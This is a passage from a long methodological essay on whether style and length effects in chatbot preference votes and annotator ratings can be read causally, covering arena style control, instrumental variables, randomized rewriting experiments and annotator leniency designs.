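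The model terms matter too. Without them, the joint estimate for bold would be 29.1% instead of 11.0%, so much of the raw pattern comes from popular models that happen to use a lot of bold. (Using those differences between models as an instrument for length is a separate idea, with its own assumptions.)

Visitors picked the pair themselves in 19% of votes, and they may have chosen models they already had opinions about. Restricting the analysis to random pairs barely changed the estimates for bold, which became 20.2% and 12.4%, but the estimate for length fell more, from 8.3% to 5.0%. This check is reassuring about the choice of models, but it doesn't make the coefficients causal, because the arena randomized the models and not the amount of bold text.

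The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. The adjusted ranking agreed no better than the raw one with capability tests that involve no human voters, although it should have if style control separates substance from presentation. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks, though chance could explain each drop. On the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 models was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting alone and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

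That is weak evidence against the adjustment, because the samples are small and several of the models that moved furthest don't appear in the index. But it leaves little support for the claim that an adjusted ranking is a better measure of ability.

### Same person, same prompt, same model

A stricter comparison is possible where one person rates several answers to the same message. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which up to four models answered each participant's opening message and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The data cover 29,347 answers from 21 models and 1,396 people. For answer $j$ in conversation $c$, the rating $Y_j$ is

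$$Y_j=a_c+u_{m(j)}+v_{p(j)}+\sum_f\gamma_f X_{jf}+e_j$$

where $X_{jf}$ is the answer's measured amount of feature $f$, $u$ allows for the model that wrote it, $v$ allows for its position on the screen, and $e_j$ is the error. The important term is $a_c$, a fixed effect for the conversation. It removes everything that the answers in one conversation share, including a harsh rater, a tired rater, an easy question and a dull topic. Arena votes have this advantage too, since a voter compares two answers to her own prompt.

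Length had the strongest association. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points (standard error 0.31), compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer points.

The term for the model removes its average quality, but a model may be especially good at cooking questions and also write at length about them, which could explain the link between length and ratings. Ratings from later in each conversation also rule out this explanation. Participants there compared two samples from the same model with the same conversation behind them, so chance largely decided which was longer, much as in the "micro experiments" of Athey and colleagues. Length was still worth 1.84 points (standard error 0.16).

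Later turns differ from opening messages in other ways, so we can't conclude that two thirds of the original association came from the models' special strengths. Some of the association does seem to be independent of which model wrote the answer. It is less clear whether that part depends on length itself, since the longer sample may also have said more. The measured features also leave most of the choice unexplained. The weights from the first turn predicted the preferred sample in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

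### What would make a coefficient causal

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three conditions for interpreting averages as causal effects. The same conditions apply to these regressions, and each can fail in a recognisable way.

The first condition, consistency, requires that the vote respond to the texts on record, and it can fail without anyone noticing. In the French data, 11.2% of the conversations continued after the vote, so measuring the whole conversation would have included text that the voter hadn't seen. *What Wins a Vote?* therefore rebuilt each answer as it stood when the vote was cast.

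The second condition is that nothing unmeasured links the texts people see to the way they vote. Loading time is a good test case. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) added it to the usual controls and found that slower answers won more often. Scale AI suggests that users may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but admits that something unmeasured may be responsible. One might guess, for instance, that models spend longer on answers that turn out better. The replay study used a congestion instrument, which slowed answers for reasons unrelated to their content, and found no clear sign that voters favoured slower ones. The two sites differ, so this doesn't refute Scale AI's explanation, but I would trust the instrument more. Controlling for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. If the thinking improves the answers, the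 adjustment penalises the model for the time it spent improving them.

Self-written prompts violate the same condition, as with the medical experts whose questions bring out the jargon they like. A fixed effect for the conversation compares answers to one expert's prompt only with each other. This removes any general tendency of experts to rate high or low, but not their taste for jargon or their disproportionate influence on the estimate.

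Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half the conversations belong to experts, who give 10 points more for each unit of jargon, and half to lay people, who give 10 points less. The average effect is zero. But the experts' niche questions produce answers that differ twice as much in jargon as the answers lay people see. A least-squares regression weights each group by the square of that spread, so experts count four times as much:

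$$\hat\beta=\frac{4\times10+1\times(-10)}{4+1}=6$$

Jargon then looks popular even though the average rater is indifferent to it. If the operator had assigned prompts at random, both groups would have seen the same spread of prompts and the estimate would have been zero.

Tastes differ with what people ask, at least for length. In the PRISM data, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones. The average weight on length also rose with the length of the prompt.

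An analyst who knows who the experts are can estimate their taste separately. Doing so depends on the third condition, overlap, which requires each kind of person to have some chance of seeing every kind of text. In the simulation by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, when users who judged helpfulness and users who judged harmlessness had each seen only prompts that suited their own aim, all three reward models scored just under 55% on the mismatched cases, barely better than guessing. Adding more mismatched prompts to the training data improved accuracy.

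Overlap between features can also be limited. Complete answers are rarely very short, so people seldom vote on answers that are both. More votes would help only if some of them were on such answers.

The three conditions together are sufficient for a causal interpretation, but not necessary. Data from several settings can sometimes make up for a weakness in one condition.

### If the association is only an association

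Defenders of the method can accept all this and reply that they don't need to know the cause. Someone who wants to predict which of two answers will win can use length as a predictor, whatever it stands for. Someone who reads a leaderboard may only want to know whether a model's position depends on its formatting. In the first round of RSI Arena, visitors ranked NVIDIA's own version of the base model above the best agent-trained one, by 1,182 points to 1,161. With style controls, their scores were 1,095 and 1,094. That is useful to know even if nobody can say why people liked the longer answers. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side for this reason.

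The reply holds only if the association is stable. Within compar:IA, the association for bold text is fairly stable. The estimate was positive in all 14 topics large enough to test, although it ranged from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics.

Associations can even change sign between settings. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined chatbots that search the web and found that answers with more citations won more often. In a smaller sample, irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient as citations that supported the claim (0.273 against 0.285). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite association among researchers judging answers to scientific questions. One standard deviation more citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning, holding constant the variety of cited sources, which these voters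 liked. The difference between the studies may come from the judges, the questions or the controls. A developer who used the first result to predict that the researchers would favor answers with more citations would have been wrong.

Training differs because it deliberately changes the answers. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the answers used to train reward models. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, accuracy on new answers similar to the training data barely changed, falling from 69.3% to 67.8%. Accuracy on answers where the two qualities diverged fell more, from 64.5% to 59.7%. The correlation in the real dataset they started from was 0.63. The defenders' reply is therefore sound for a leaderboard that describes past votes, but much weaker for a company that plans to optimise against the coefficients.

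### Is length a bias?

Several results suggest that people can have good reason to care about length, although the name "length bias" assumes they shouldn't. In the French votes, length mattered most among short answers, where one standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among answers longer than the median. We would expect this pattern if extra words add useful content until the question has been answered. The median answer in PRISM had only 57 words, which may partly explain why length mattered so much there.

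*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which developers weakened the link between a reward model's scores and length. The reward models then predicted human preferences less accurately overall, and failed more than twice as often on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also notes that corrections for length tend to go too far. It proposes the narrower goal that length should not affect the reward among equally correct answers. Its test uses school mathematics, where a correct solution can be shortened or padded and remain correct.

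Arena logs rarely record whether an answer was correct, so style control can't aim at this target. Take the earlier example in which raters reward only correctness, and 80% of long answers but only 40% of short ones are correct, and suppose that this holds for two models alike. Model P writes long answers nine times out of ten and model Q once in ten. P is then correct 76% of the time and Q 44%. A simple linear adjustment finds that long answers do better by 0.4 within each model, so the model terms offer no protection. It multiplies 0.4 by the difference in how often the two write at length (0.8) and subtracts the result from P's lead:

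$$(0.76-0.44)-0.4\times0.8=0$$

The models tie in the adjusted ranking, although P gets far more questions right and voters have no bias. If voters had instead rewarded padding, the votes and the lengths could have been exactly the same, and removing P's lead would have been correct.

Separating the two cases requires information that the votes don't contain. One approach is to rewrite answers at a new length and have people judge them again. *JudgmentBench* (2026) did this, but cautions that rewriting to a word target may also change the quality.

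RSI Arena reports a result that is hard to interpret. One agent received the votes on its first chatbot and trained a second, whose median answer was 508 tokens, up from 61. Even with length controlled, the chatbot's deficit against NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. The new answers may have been better in other ways, or a single coefficient for length may not capture how little use people have for a 61-token answer.

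The right ranking of P and Q depends on how it will be used. A company that will cap every answer at the same length should expect P and Q to do equally well, provided the statistical model's assumptions about the cap's effect hold. Users who get the answers without a cap are better off with P.

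## The case for running experiments instead

The votes on models P and Q could not show whether raters reward correctness or length. The operator could find out by preparing a short and a long version of each correct answer and randomly choosing which one each rater sees. Sceptics of natural experiments start from this possibility. Economists rely on natural experiments because they cannot assign military service or schooling at random. A company that collects ratings controls the rating page, so it has less reason to wait for an accident such as a server bug.

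In *Better LATE Than Nothing*, Imbens (2009) defends using instruments to estimate the local average treatment effect (LATE), a concept he helped to introduce. But he calls instrumental estimates "a distinct second best to randomized experiments", and says that anyone who controls treatment assignment has "little to gain, and much to lose" by giving up that control.

### Instruments that pick the question

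Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, imagines World Bank economists who want to know whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. Prosperous cities are more likely to have stations, so the economists look for an instrument, such as a government scheme that designates some cities as infrastructure zones. Their estimate is the average effect in cities that built a station because of the designation, but the Bank never asked about those cities in particular. Deaton compares the economists to people who could aim a light but "choose to let it fall where it may" and then announce that they were looking for whatever it lights up.

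He accepts that the estimate is local, but objects that nobody says beforehand which cities it covers or explains why a station helps in one city and not in another. He thinks the research should mainly study why the effect differs.

Choosing the zones by coin toss wouldn't remove this difficulty, because some cities would build a station anyway and the effect there may differ. The fact-search panel has the same problem. The panel experiment's estimate of −0.5 covers the 40% of items that annotators check only when they have the panel. Suppose checking lowers ratings by 1.1 points on the 20% they always check, because those answers look the most suspicious. The average effect over all items that annotators with the panel check would then be −0.7, but the company couldn't learn this from the experiment.

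An average can also hide opposite effects. Heckman and Urzúa (2021), in *Comparing IV With Explicitly Formulated Economic Structural Models*, lecture notes based on their 2010 article, simulate people who can finish high school, drop out, or take an equivalency certificate called the GED. Making the certificate easier to get draws 3.20% of the population away from dropping out and 2.43% away from finishing school. The outcome improves by 0.199 for the would-be dropouts and worsens by 0.336 for the would-be graduates. The instrumental estimate is the weighted average:

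$$\frac{3.20}{5.63}\times0.199-\frac{2.43}{5.63}\times0.336=-0.032$$

An analyst who saw only the −0.032 might conclude that the certificate hardly matters. A company could be misled in a similar way if it used the panel to estimate the effect of panel searches in particular. Some of those searches would replace no check at all and might lower ratings, while others would replace a more thorough search in the annotator's own browser and might raise ratings.

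Heckman and Urzúa recommend what they call Marschak's Maxim, which is to answer a well-posed question with as few assumptions as possible. They say an instrument is the right tool under this rule when someone wants to know the average gain over people's next-best alternative. Separating the two groups of switchers requires an explicit model of how people choose, plus either assumptions about the distribution of unobserved traits or data from situations in which one of the options practically disappears. Economists rarely find such situations, but a feedback company could come close to creating one by blocking outside searches on the work computers of a random group of annotators.

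Wolpin and Rosenzweig (2000), in *Natural "Natural Experiments" in Economics*, reviewed twenty studies that used natural events as instruments. They found that the studies often left out assumptions about behaviour, markets and technology that their interpretations needed, and that relaxing some of those assumptions changed what the results meant. The Vietnam draft lottery illustrates the problem. According to *Long-Term Economic Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription* (2008), military service reduced men's civilian work experience but also gave them subsidised higher education, and both probably affect pay. The lottery-based estimate of the effect on earnings in 2000 was close to zero, which could reflect either two small effects or two large ones that cancel out.

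Exclusion still holds here, since both effects come from serving, but the analyst needs to know something about work and schooling to interpret the estimate. Checking facts also has several effects. It turns up errors, and it takes time, so an annotator who earns a fixed fee per item may read the rest of the answer less carefully. A company that finds lower ratings after checks would want to know which effect is responsible. Keane, another economist in this debate, argues that researchers can learn nothing of interest from even an ideal instrument without theoretical assumptions.

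### Better LATE than nothing

Imbens was replying to early versions of the papers by Deaton and by Heckman and Urzúa. He mainly argued that compliers are often the only people whose responses researchers can estimate from the data. Men in poor health would not have served whatever their lottery number, so even with more theory, researchers cannot use the lottery to learn how service would have affected their earnings. The compliers may even be the right group to study if, for example, the government wants to compensate men whom the draft forced into service.

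One alternative is to insist on the average for everybody and report the range of values that the data allow. For the fact-search panel, this range is easy to work out. The company doesn't know how annotators would have rated the always-takers unchecked, or the never-takers checked, but on a five-point scale each missing rating must lie between 1 and 5. The average effect of checking over all items is therefore at least

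$$0.2\,(2.6-5)+0.4\,(-0.5)+0.4\,(1-4.3)=-2.0$$

and at most

$$0.2\,(2.6-1)+0.4\,(-0.5)+0.4\,(5-4.3)=+0.4$$

If checking had instead raised the compliers' ratings by half a point, with everything else unchanged, the range would have been −1.6 to +0.8. The two ranges overlap so much that a manager who saw only the range would miss the most informative part of the experiment. Imbens does not object to reporting such ranges, but wants the estimate for compliers reported as well.

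Imbens also disagrees with Deaton about the reduced form. Deaton considers it simpler and more useful for discussion than the instrumental estimate. Imbens says that researchers prefer the instrumental estimate because they expect it to carry over better to other settings. Suppose a second company installs a less convenient panel that raises checking by 20 percentage points instead of 40. The panel's effect on the mean rating would fall from −0.2 to −0.1, but the estimated effect of checking would stay at −0.5 if the compliers in the two companies were alike. Deaton objects that nobody has shown that they are.

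Imbens suggests handling the problem of applying results to other settings by collecting several imperfect estimates. He imagines California officials considering smaller school classes, with evidence from an experiment in Tennessee, a study of class-size cutoffs in Israel and a study of natural variation in Connecticut. None is about California, but together they are more useful than any one alone. He is less optimistic about combining ordinary observational studies, because the same selection may bias all of them in the same direction. The same caution applies to style control, since arenas in different countries may share confounders.

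Deaton only partly supports the sceptics' case for experiments. He denies that experiments produce more credible knowledge than other methods, and argues that evaluations of single projects are too narrow to explain why something works, but he welcomes experiments that test a mechanism. Imbens puts randomised experiments at the top of the hierarchy of evidence. He cites Robert LaLonde's 1986 test, which found that statistical methods applied to non-experimental data could not reliably reproduce the results of a randomised job-training programme. An arena could run the same kind of test by estimating the coefficient on response length from its logs, then randomising length for similar visitors and comparing the results.

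Imbens's defence of local estimates is convincing for feedback when an analyst has only the logs. It is much weaker when a company could run the relevant experiment next week, as his own ranking of the methods implies.

### When the instrument has an effect of its own

If the exclusion restriction fails, the instrumental estimate is wrong even for the compliers. Deaton thinks economists often overlook this because they confuse being external with meeting the exclusion restriction. An earthquake that destroys railway stations is external, meaning that neither poverty nor the railways caused it. It is still a bad instrument for the effect of stations on poverty, because earthquakes destroy homes and factories too. A random draw by a labelling program is also external, since nobody's mood or ability influenced it, but it may affect ratings by several routes.

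Mellon, a political scientist, found a systematic way to look for such routes. Many researchers use the weather as an instrument for different causes, and each cause that one study attributes to the weather is a possible violation in all the others. His review of 289 studies found 194 variables that had been linked to the weather. In a feedback company, one analyst might use the panel as an instrument for checking facts and another for time spent on the page. They can't both be right unless the extra time is just the time spent checking.

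The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let $\beta$ be the effect of checking, assumed for now to be the same for every item, and let $\gamma$ be the panel's direct effect on the rating, for instance because it makes annotators feel watched. Then

$$Y=\alpha+\beta D+\gamma Z+U$$

where $U$ stands for everything else that affects the rating and is unrelated to $Z$, because the company assigned the panel at random. Write $\pi$ for the first stage. The panel changes the mean rating by $\beta\pi$ through checking and by $\gamma$ directly, so the reduced form is $\beta\pi+\gamma$. Dividing by the first stage gives

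$$\text{Wald estimate}=\frac{\beta\pi+\gamma}{\pi}=\beta+\frac{\gamma}{\pi}$$

If the effect of checking varies between items but the direct effect doesn't, $\beta$ is the average effect of checking for the compliers. The error is $\gamma/\pi$. A direct effect of −0.04 points produces an error of −0.1 points if the panel raises checking by 40 percentage points, but an error of −2 points, half the width of the five-point scale, if the panel raises checking by only 2 percentage points.

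Nobody can observe $\gamma$ separately in this experiment, but an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) develops methods for this and applies them to retirement saving, the demand for margarine and the returns to schooling. In the simplest version, the analyst chooses a range of plausible values for $\gamma$, subtracts each value from the reduced form before dividing, and reports an interval that covers all the resulting estimates and their sampling error. The ordinary method is the special case in which the range contains only zero.

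For the panel, each assumed direct effect implies a different effect of checking:

| Assumed direct effect of the panel | Implied effect of checking |
|---|---|
| +0.05 | −0.625 |
| 0 | −0.5 |
| −0.05 | −0.375 |
| −0.10 | −0.25 |
| −0.20 | 0 |

Suppose the estimate of −0.5 has a standard error of 0.075 (also an invented figure), and the standard error is the same in every row. The usual 95% interval is about −0.65 to −0.35. If the company allows for any direct effect between −0.10 and zero, the interval widens to about −0.65 to −0.10. It reaches zero when the company allows for direct effects as large as −0.14, which would mean that nerves and hints account for 70% of the panel's total effect on ratings. That seems unlikely for an unobtrusive panel, so the claim that checking lowers ratings is fairly safe, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

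A weak instrument would fail this test. If the panel raised checking by 2 percentage points and each check lowered the rating by half a point, the mean rating would fall by 0.01 points, so a direct effect of 0.01 points could explain the entire result.

The analysis depends on the range the analyst chooses, and an analyst who likes the result may choose a narrow one. To constrain this choice, van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018) propose estimating the direct effect among cases where the instrument can't change the supposed cause. For the panel, these cases could be poems, which usually contain no facts to check. If annotators with the panel rate poems 0.05 points lower than annotators without it, the company can use −0.05 for $\gamma$ and estimate the effect of checking at −0.375. This works only if the direct effect is the same for poems as for other items. Feeling watched might make an annotator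 stricter about both, but a hint that the company values accuracy would probably affect factual answers more, and poem ratings wouldn't show that extra effect.

The sceptic would instead require checks on a random selection of items. But an annotator can tick a box without searching, or take the requirement as a sign that the answer is suspect. The random requirement is then another instrument, and researchers have to defend its exclusion restriction too. Randomising the answers avoids the compliance problem, because raters have to judge whatever the company shows them.

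### Cautious and confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They suspected that people believe a false statement more readily when it sounds confident or learned. Five language models of the time, including Llama 2, wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One told the model to be authoritative and persuasive, another to be cautious and uncertain. Two more asked for complex or very simple language, and a baseline version had no such instruction. Crowdworkers then judged 1,500 answers without seeing the instructions. Separate groups rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity, for 7,200 annotations in all. The mean ratings on the five-point scales were as follows:

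| Hidden instruction | Assertiveness | Complexity | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.58 | 2.81 | 3.75 |
| Authoritative | 3.73 | 2.93 | 3.84 |
| Cautious | 2.83 | 2.52 | 2.95 |
| Complex language | 3.77 | 3.30 | 3.86 |
| Simple language | 3.12 | 2.15 | 3.25 |

The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so Hosking and colleagues carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, by 16.2 percentage points for answers written without an instruction, 22.3 points for authoritative answers and only 5.3 points for cautious ones. The crowdworkers' judgments alone would have been misleading. Crowdworkers marked factual errors more often in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the cautious answers actually contained fewer, probably because they were shorter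 and made fewer claims.

This is good evidence that a confident manner makes raters miss errors, but it has weaknesses. The experts were the researchers themselves, who acknowledge that their judgments aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, so the remaining cautious answers may cover easier requests than the others. They report that including the refusals doesn't change the conclusions much.

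The table also shows how hard it is to vary one feature at a time. Asking for complex language raised assertiveness slightly more than asking for authority did, and asking for simple language made the answers sound less sure. This is a problem for estimating the effect of assertiveness itself, because the hidden instruction then serves as an instrument. Compared with no instruction, the authoritative instruction raised quality by 0.09 and assertiveness by 0.15, a ratio of 0.6. The cautious instruction lowered them by 0.80 and 0.75, a ratio of about 1.1. The 0.6 is probably imprecise because a first stage of 0.15 is small. Neither ratio isolates assertiveness, since complexity changed in both cases and length changed at least in the cautious one.

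In a related experiment, the same team used an attention check that didn't require rewriting any answers. They paired some answers with prompts the model hadn't written them for. Raters rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Neither fault depends on the prompt, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. A bad overall impression seems to spread to judgments about particular faults.

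### Rewriting an answer twice

An experimenter can have a model change one attribute of an existing answer instead of generating a new answer from different instructions. The model usually changes other things too. It may correct typos, drop a table or change the style, and an experimenter who compares the original with the rewrite will mistake the effects of these changes for effects of the attribute.

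*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by rewriting twice. In an invented example, a reward model gives a friendly answer 5.0, an unfriendly rewrite of it 3.8, and a friendly rewrite of that rewrite 4.4. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives friendliness an effect of 1.2. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0.6, and the other 0.6 comes from side effects of rewriting. The second comparison is fairer because both texts have been through the rewriter, but it only works if the side effects of rewriting once and rewriting twice change the score by about the same amount.

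Double rewriting can't remove the effect of a feature that changes every time the attribute does. If the rewriter always adds detail when making an answer friendlier and cuts detail when making it less friendly, the 0.6 still includes the effect of detail.

The method also measures reward models, not people. A reward model learns from ratings that may already be confounded. Suppose raters care only about correctness, and long answers in the dataset are more often correct. A reward model that can't recognise a correct answer may learn to score length instead. Reber and colleagues' method could then correctly show that length raises the reward, even though the raters don't care about length. A company trying to repair its reward model needs this information, but it shouldn't be read as a finding about the raters.

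In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generated pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and other pairs with similar lengths but different content, and trained a reward model on both. The reward model favoured length less, and the language model trained with it wrote more concisely. A company could also show such pairs to its annotators. Their choices between answers with similar content would show how much they reward length alone, to the extent that the content really is the same.

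### Costs, side effects and old data

Reward models can score thousands of rewrites cheaply, but human judgments cost money. An experimenter needs about 4,900 votes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52% win rate from a 50% one at the usual 5% significance level. A large arena collects many times that number, but 4,900 votes cover only one feature and one kind of rater. An experiment can vary several features at once and use each vote to estimate all their effects, though measuring how the features interact takes many more votes.

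Experiments can also change the behaviour they are supposed to measure. A rater who sees two versions of an answer that differ only in length will notice the length and may form opinions about it, whereas in ordinary work length is one difference among many. The experimenter can reduce this problem by showing the two versions to different people, each beside the same third answer. Recruited participants may also differ from the people whose ratings train models. Hosking and colleagues used crowdworkers with perfect approval records on earlier tasks, who may be more careful than a contractor at the end of a shift. Instead of recruiting participants, a company could mix altered answers into its normal queue. An arena that did the same would deliberately give some visitors worse answers to real questions, and Imbens includes ethical concerns of this kind among the reasons for settling for something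 less than an experiment.

Experimenters also test only what they think of. Probably no one would have planned a trial of what the French arena's server bug did to replayed answers.

Finally, a company can't randomise the conditions under which past ratings were made. It can show old answers to new raters, but it can't rerun the original annotators' sessions, with the same page and the same preceding items. If it wants to know whether tired or hurried annotators distorted the ratings that trained a model two years ago, a new experiment can show only that such distortion is possible. To estimate how much it affected those ratings, the company needs variation captured in its records from that time.

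## Annotator assignment as an instrument

The choice of annotator for each item can be a source of useful variation in old records. If a program made that choice at random, the items that a harsh annotator received were no worse on average than anyone else's. Economists often use random assignment to judges, patent examiners and doctors in the same way. Using it for ratings is disputed because annotators may differ in standards, habits and knowledge at the same time, and the analyst usually wants to know the effect of only one of these.

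### How the method works for judges and patent examiners

In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey compared trial judges who received defendants at random. The harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. The same study described an experiment in which over a hundred mathematics teachers gave one exam paper grades ranging from 28 to 92. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) counts at least 136 studies that have since used differences between decision-makers to estimate causal effects.

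Leniency is how often a decision-maker gives the favourable verdict on comparable cases. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, explain the method with patents. Start-ups that win their first patent file more applications later, but this may be because they have better scientists. In an invented example, suppose the patent office tosses a coin to send each application to a soft examiner, who grants 75%, or a tough one, who grants 55%. The two examiners then handle similar firms. If the soft examiner's firms go on to file 2.5 further applications on average and the tough examiner's firms 2.3, the extra patents are the only explanation apart from chance. Dividing the difference of 0.2 applications by the difference of 0.2 in grant rates gives one further application per patent granted. This is the same Wald estimate as for the fact-search panel, with the examiner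 in place of the panel.

With many examiners, the instrument is the leniency $\ell$ of whichever examiner got the case. For treatment $D$ (the patent) and outcome $Y$ (later filings), the estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\ell)}{\mathrm{Cov}(D,\ell)}$$

The exclusion restriction requires that examiners affect a firm's later filings only by granting or refusing the patent. This is plausible because an examiner makes a narrow decision and the firm then operates independently for years. Using data on 32,514 first-time applications, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues estimate that a patent raises the share of firms that apply again by 17 percentage points (standard error 5.5). Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants directly gives 23 points.

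### In feedback, the verdict is usually the outcome

In the patent study, the examiner's verdict is the treatment, and the outcome comes later. People who study feedback mostly want to explain the verdict itself. Knowing an annotator's leniency doesn't help with that, because it is part of what they are trying to explain.

Random assignment of annotators still has three uses. An analyst can measure how much ratings depend on who gives them, which requires only random assignment. She can estimate the later effects of an accept or reject label, which is the original leniency design. She can also use differences in annotators' habits, such as how often they check facts, to explain their ratings. This third use is the most tempting and rests on assumptions that are much harder to defend.

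### How much depends on the annotator

If assignment was random, annotators' average ratings differ only because of the annotators themselves and chance. Suppose that ratings have a variance of 1 and each annotator rates 40 items. The averages of identical annotators would still vary by chance, with a variance of 1/40, or 0.025. If the observed averages have a variance of 0.09, about 0.065 of that comes from real differences between annotators, so which annotator rated an item explains roughly 6.5% of the variation in ratings.

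Published estimates of how much of the variance in ratings is due to annotator identity range from almost nothing to more than a quarter. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators each rated all the emojis that several language models had chosen for a set of sentences. Leaving aside differences between the models, annotator identity accounted for 29.1% of the variance, and the interaction between annotator and item, where one person likes an item that another dislikes, accounted for 22.9%. With the models included, annotators accounted for 22.1% of the total variance and models for 0.7%. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first, fourth or last depending on which annotator the researchers left out. However, emoji choice is an unusually subjective task, and three people are too few to show how much annotators differ in general.

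At the other extreme, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that nine annotators' scores on 300 model answers had an average correlation of 0.967. The reliability of their combined score was 0.996, which implies about 0.965 for a single annotator. Annotator identity and random error together therefore explain only about 4% of the variance. The choice of answers may explain part of the contrast. If some answers are excellent and others very poor, most of the variance will come from the answers, even when the annotators have quite different standards.

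Neither study used the kind of data that companies train on. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, come closer with data from OpenAI's early research on RLHF, in which 15 identified raters scored news summaries from 19 sources on seven-point scales. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score }k)}{P(\text{score }k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

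Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of summary $n$, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on dimension $i$ (such as coherence), $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $\tau_{jk}$ lets each rater use the scale differently. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters also overused the middle of the scale. When two people scored the same summary, their agreement beyond chance was 0.31 for coherence and 0.50 for factual accuracy, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values partly to the large number of top scores. Adjusting for severity changed the ranking of the systems, but the model had to be fitted to each system separately, so comparisons between systems are less reliable than those between raters.

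Larger public datasets would let an analyst calculate the share that annotator identity explains. In MultiPref, which *ResponseRank* (2025) uses to train reward models, 227 annotators judged 10,461 comparisons, with two experts and two crowdworkers judging each one. PRISM also identifies its participants, but they wrote their own prompts, so differences between their ratings partly reflect what they asked. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer2 dataset at first contained only mean scores and now includes the individual annotations. Individual annotations show that people disagree, but an analyst also needs an identifier that links each annotator's ratings across items to tell whether the same person is always the harsh one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*,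 say that standard evaluations lack such identifiers.

They also show that ignoring raters' identities makes results look more certain than they are. Their simulations compare a model that matches human ratings with one whose ratings they deliberately corrupted. In one dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each item and 0.045 when it kept the same raters across items. In data on toxic comments, which people rated in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

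### What a label does afterwards

Suppose a randomly chosen annotator accepts or rejects each answer, and a second reviewer who sees that verdict makes the final decision. The reviewer usually agrees with the annotator. She may be deferring to the first verdict, or she may just see the same merits and faults.

The first annotator's leniency can separate the two explanations, because a lenient annotator accepts some answers that a strict one would reject. In a hypothetical case, lenient annotators accept 80% of answers and strict ones accept 60%. The reviewer then approves 66% of the answers first labeled by lenient annotators and 60% of those first labeled by strict ones. Dividing the 6-point difference in approval by the 20-point difference in acceptance gives 0.3, so an accept label raises the chance of final approval by 30 percentage points for answers whose first verdict depends on the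 annotator.

Using annotator assignment as an instrument requires the annotator to influence the reviewer only through the annotator's verdict. Many projects also ask for a written justification, as NVIDIA's did, and strict annotators may write more persuasive ones. Chyn and colleagues give a similar example from the courts. A judge who decides whether to detain a defendant before trial may also decide whether the court provides a lawyer, and both decisions can affect the court's verdict. The company could avoid the problem by hiding the justification from the reviewer.

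If that is impossible, an analyst can at least look for the second channel in the data. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest this for patents, where lenient examiners might also be faster, and speed might matter to a start-up. The analyst keeps the same instrument and treatment but replaces the outcome with review time. If examiners who grant more patents also take less time, the original estimate is in doubt. The analyst can then treat speed as a second treatment, but that generally requires a patent to have the same effect on every firm.

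The effect of labels on the trained model is harder to estimate with this instrument. The company trains one reward model on all its labels, so no item has a separate outcome to compare with the others. To get separate outcomes, it would have to train several reward models, each on labels from different annotators.

### Using annotators' habits

Even without a fact-search panel, annotators differ in how often they check facts. Suppose some check 60% of their items and give an average rating of 3.4, while others check 20% and give an average of 3.8. A program assigned the items at random, so the two groups rated similar items. Dividing the difference in average rating (−0.4) by the difference in checking rate (0.4) suggests that checking an item lowers its rating by one point.

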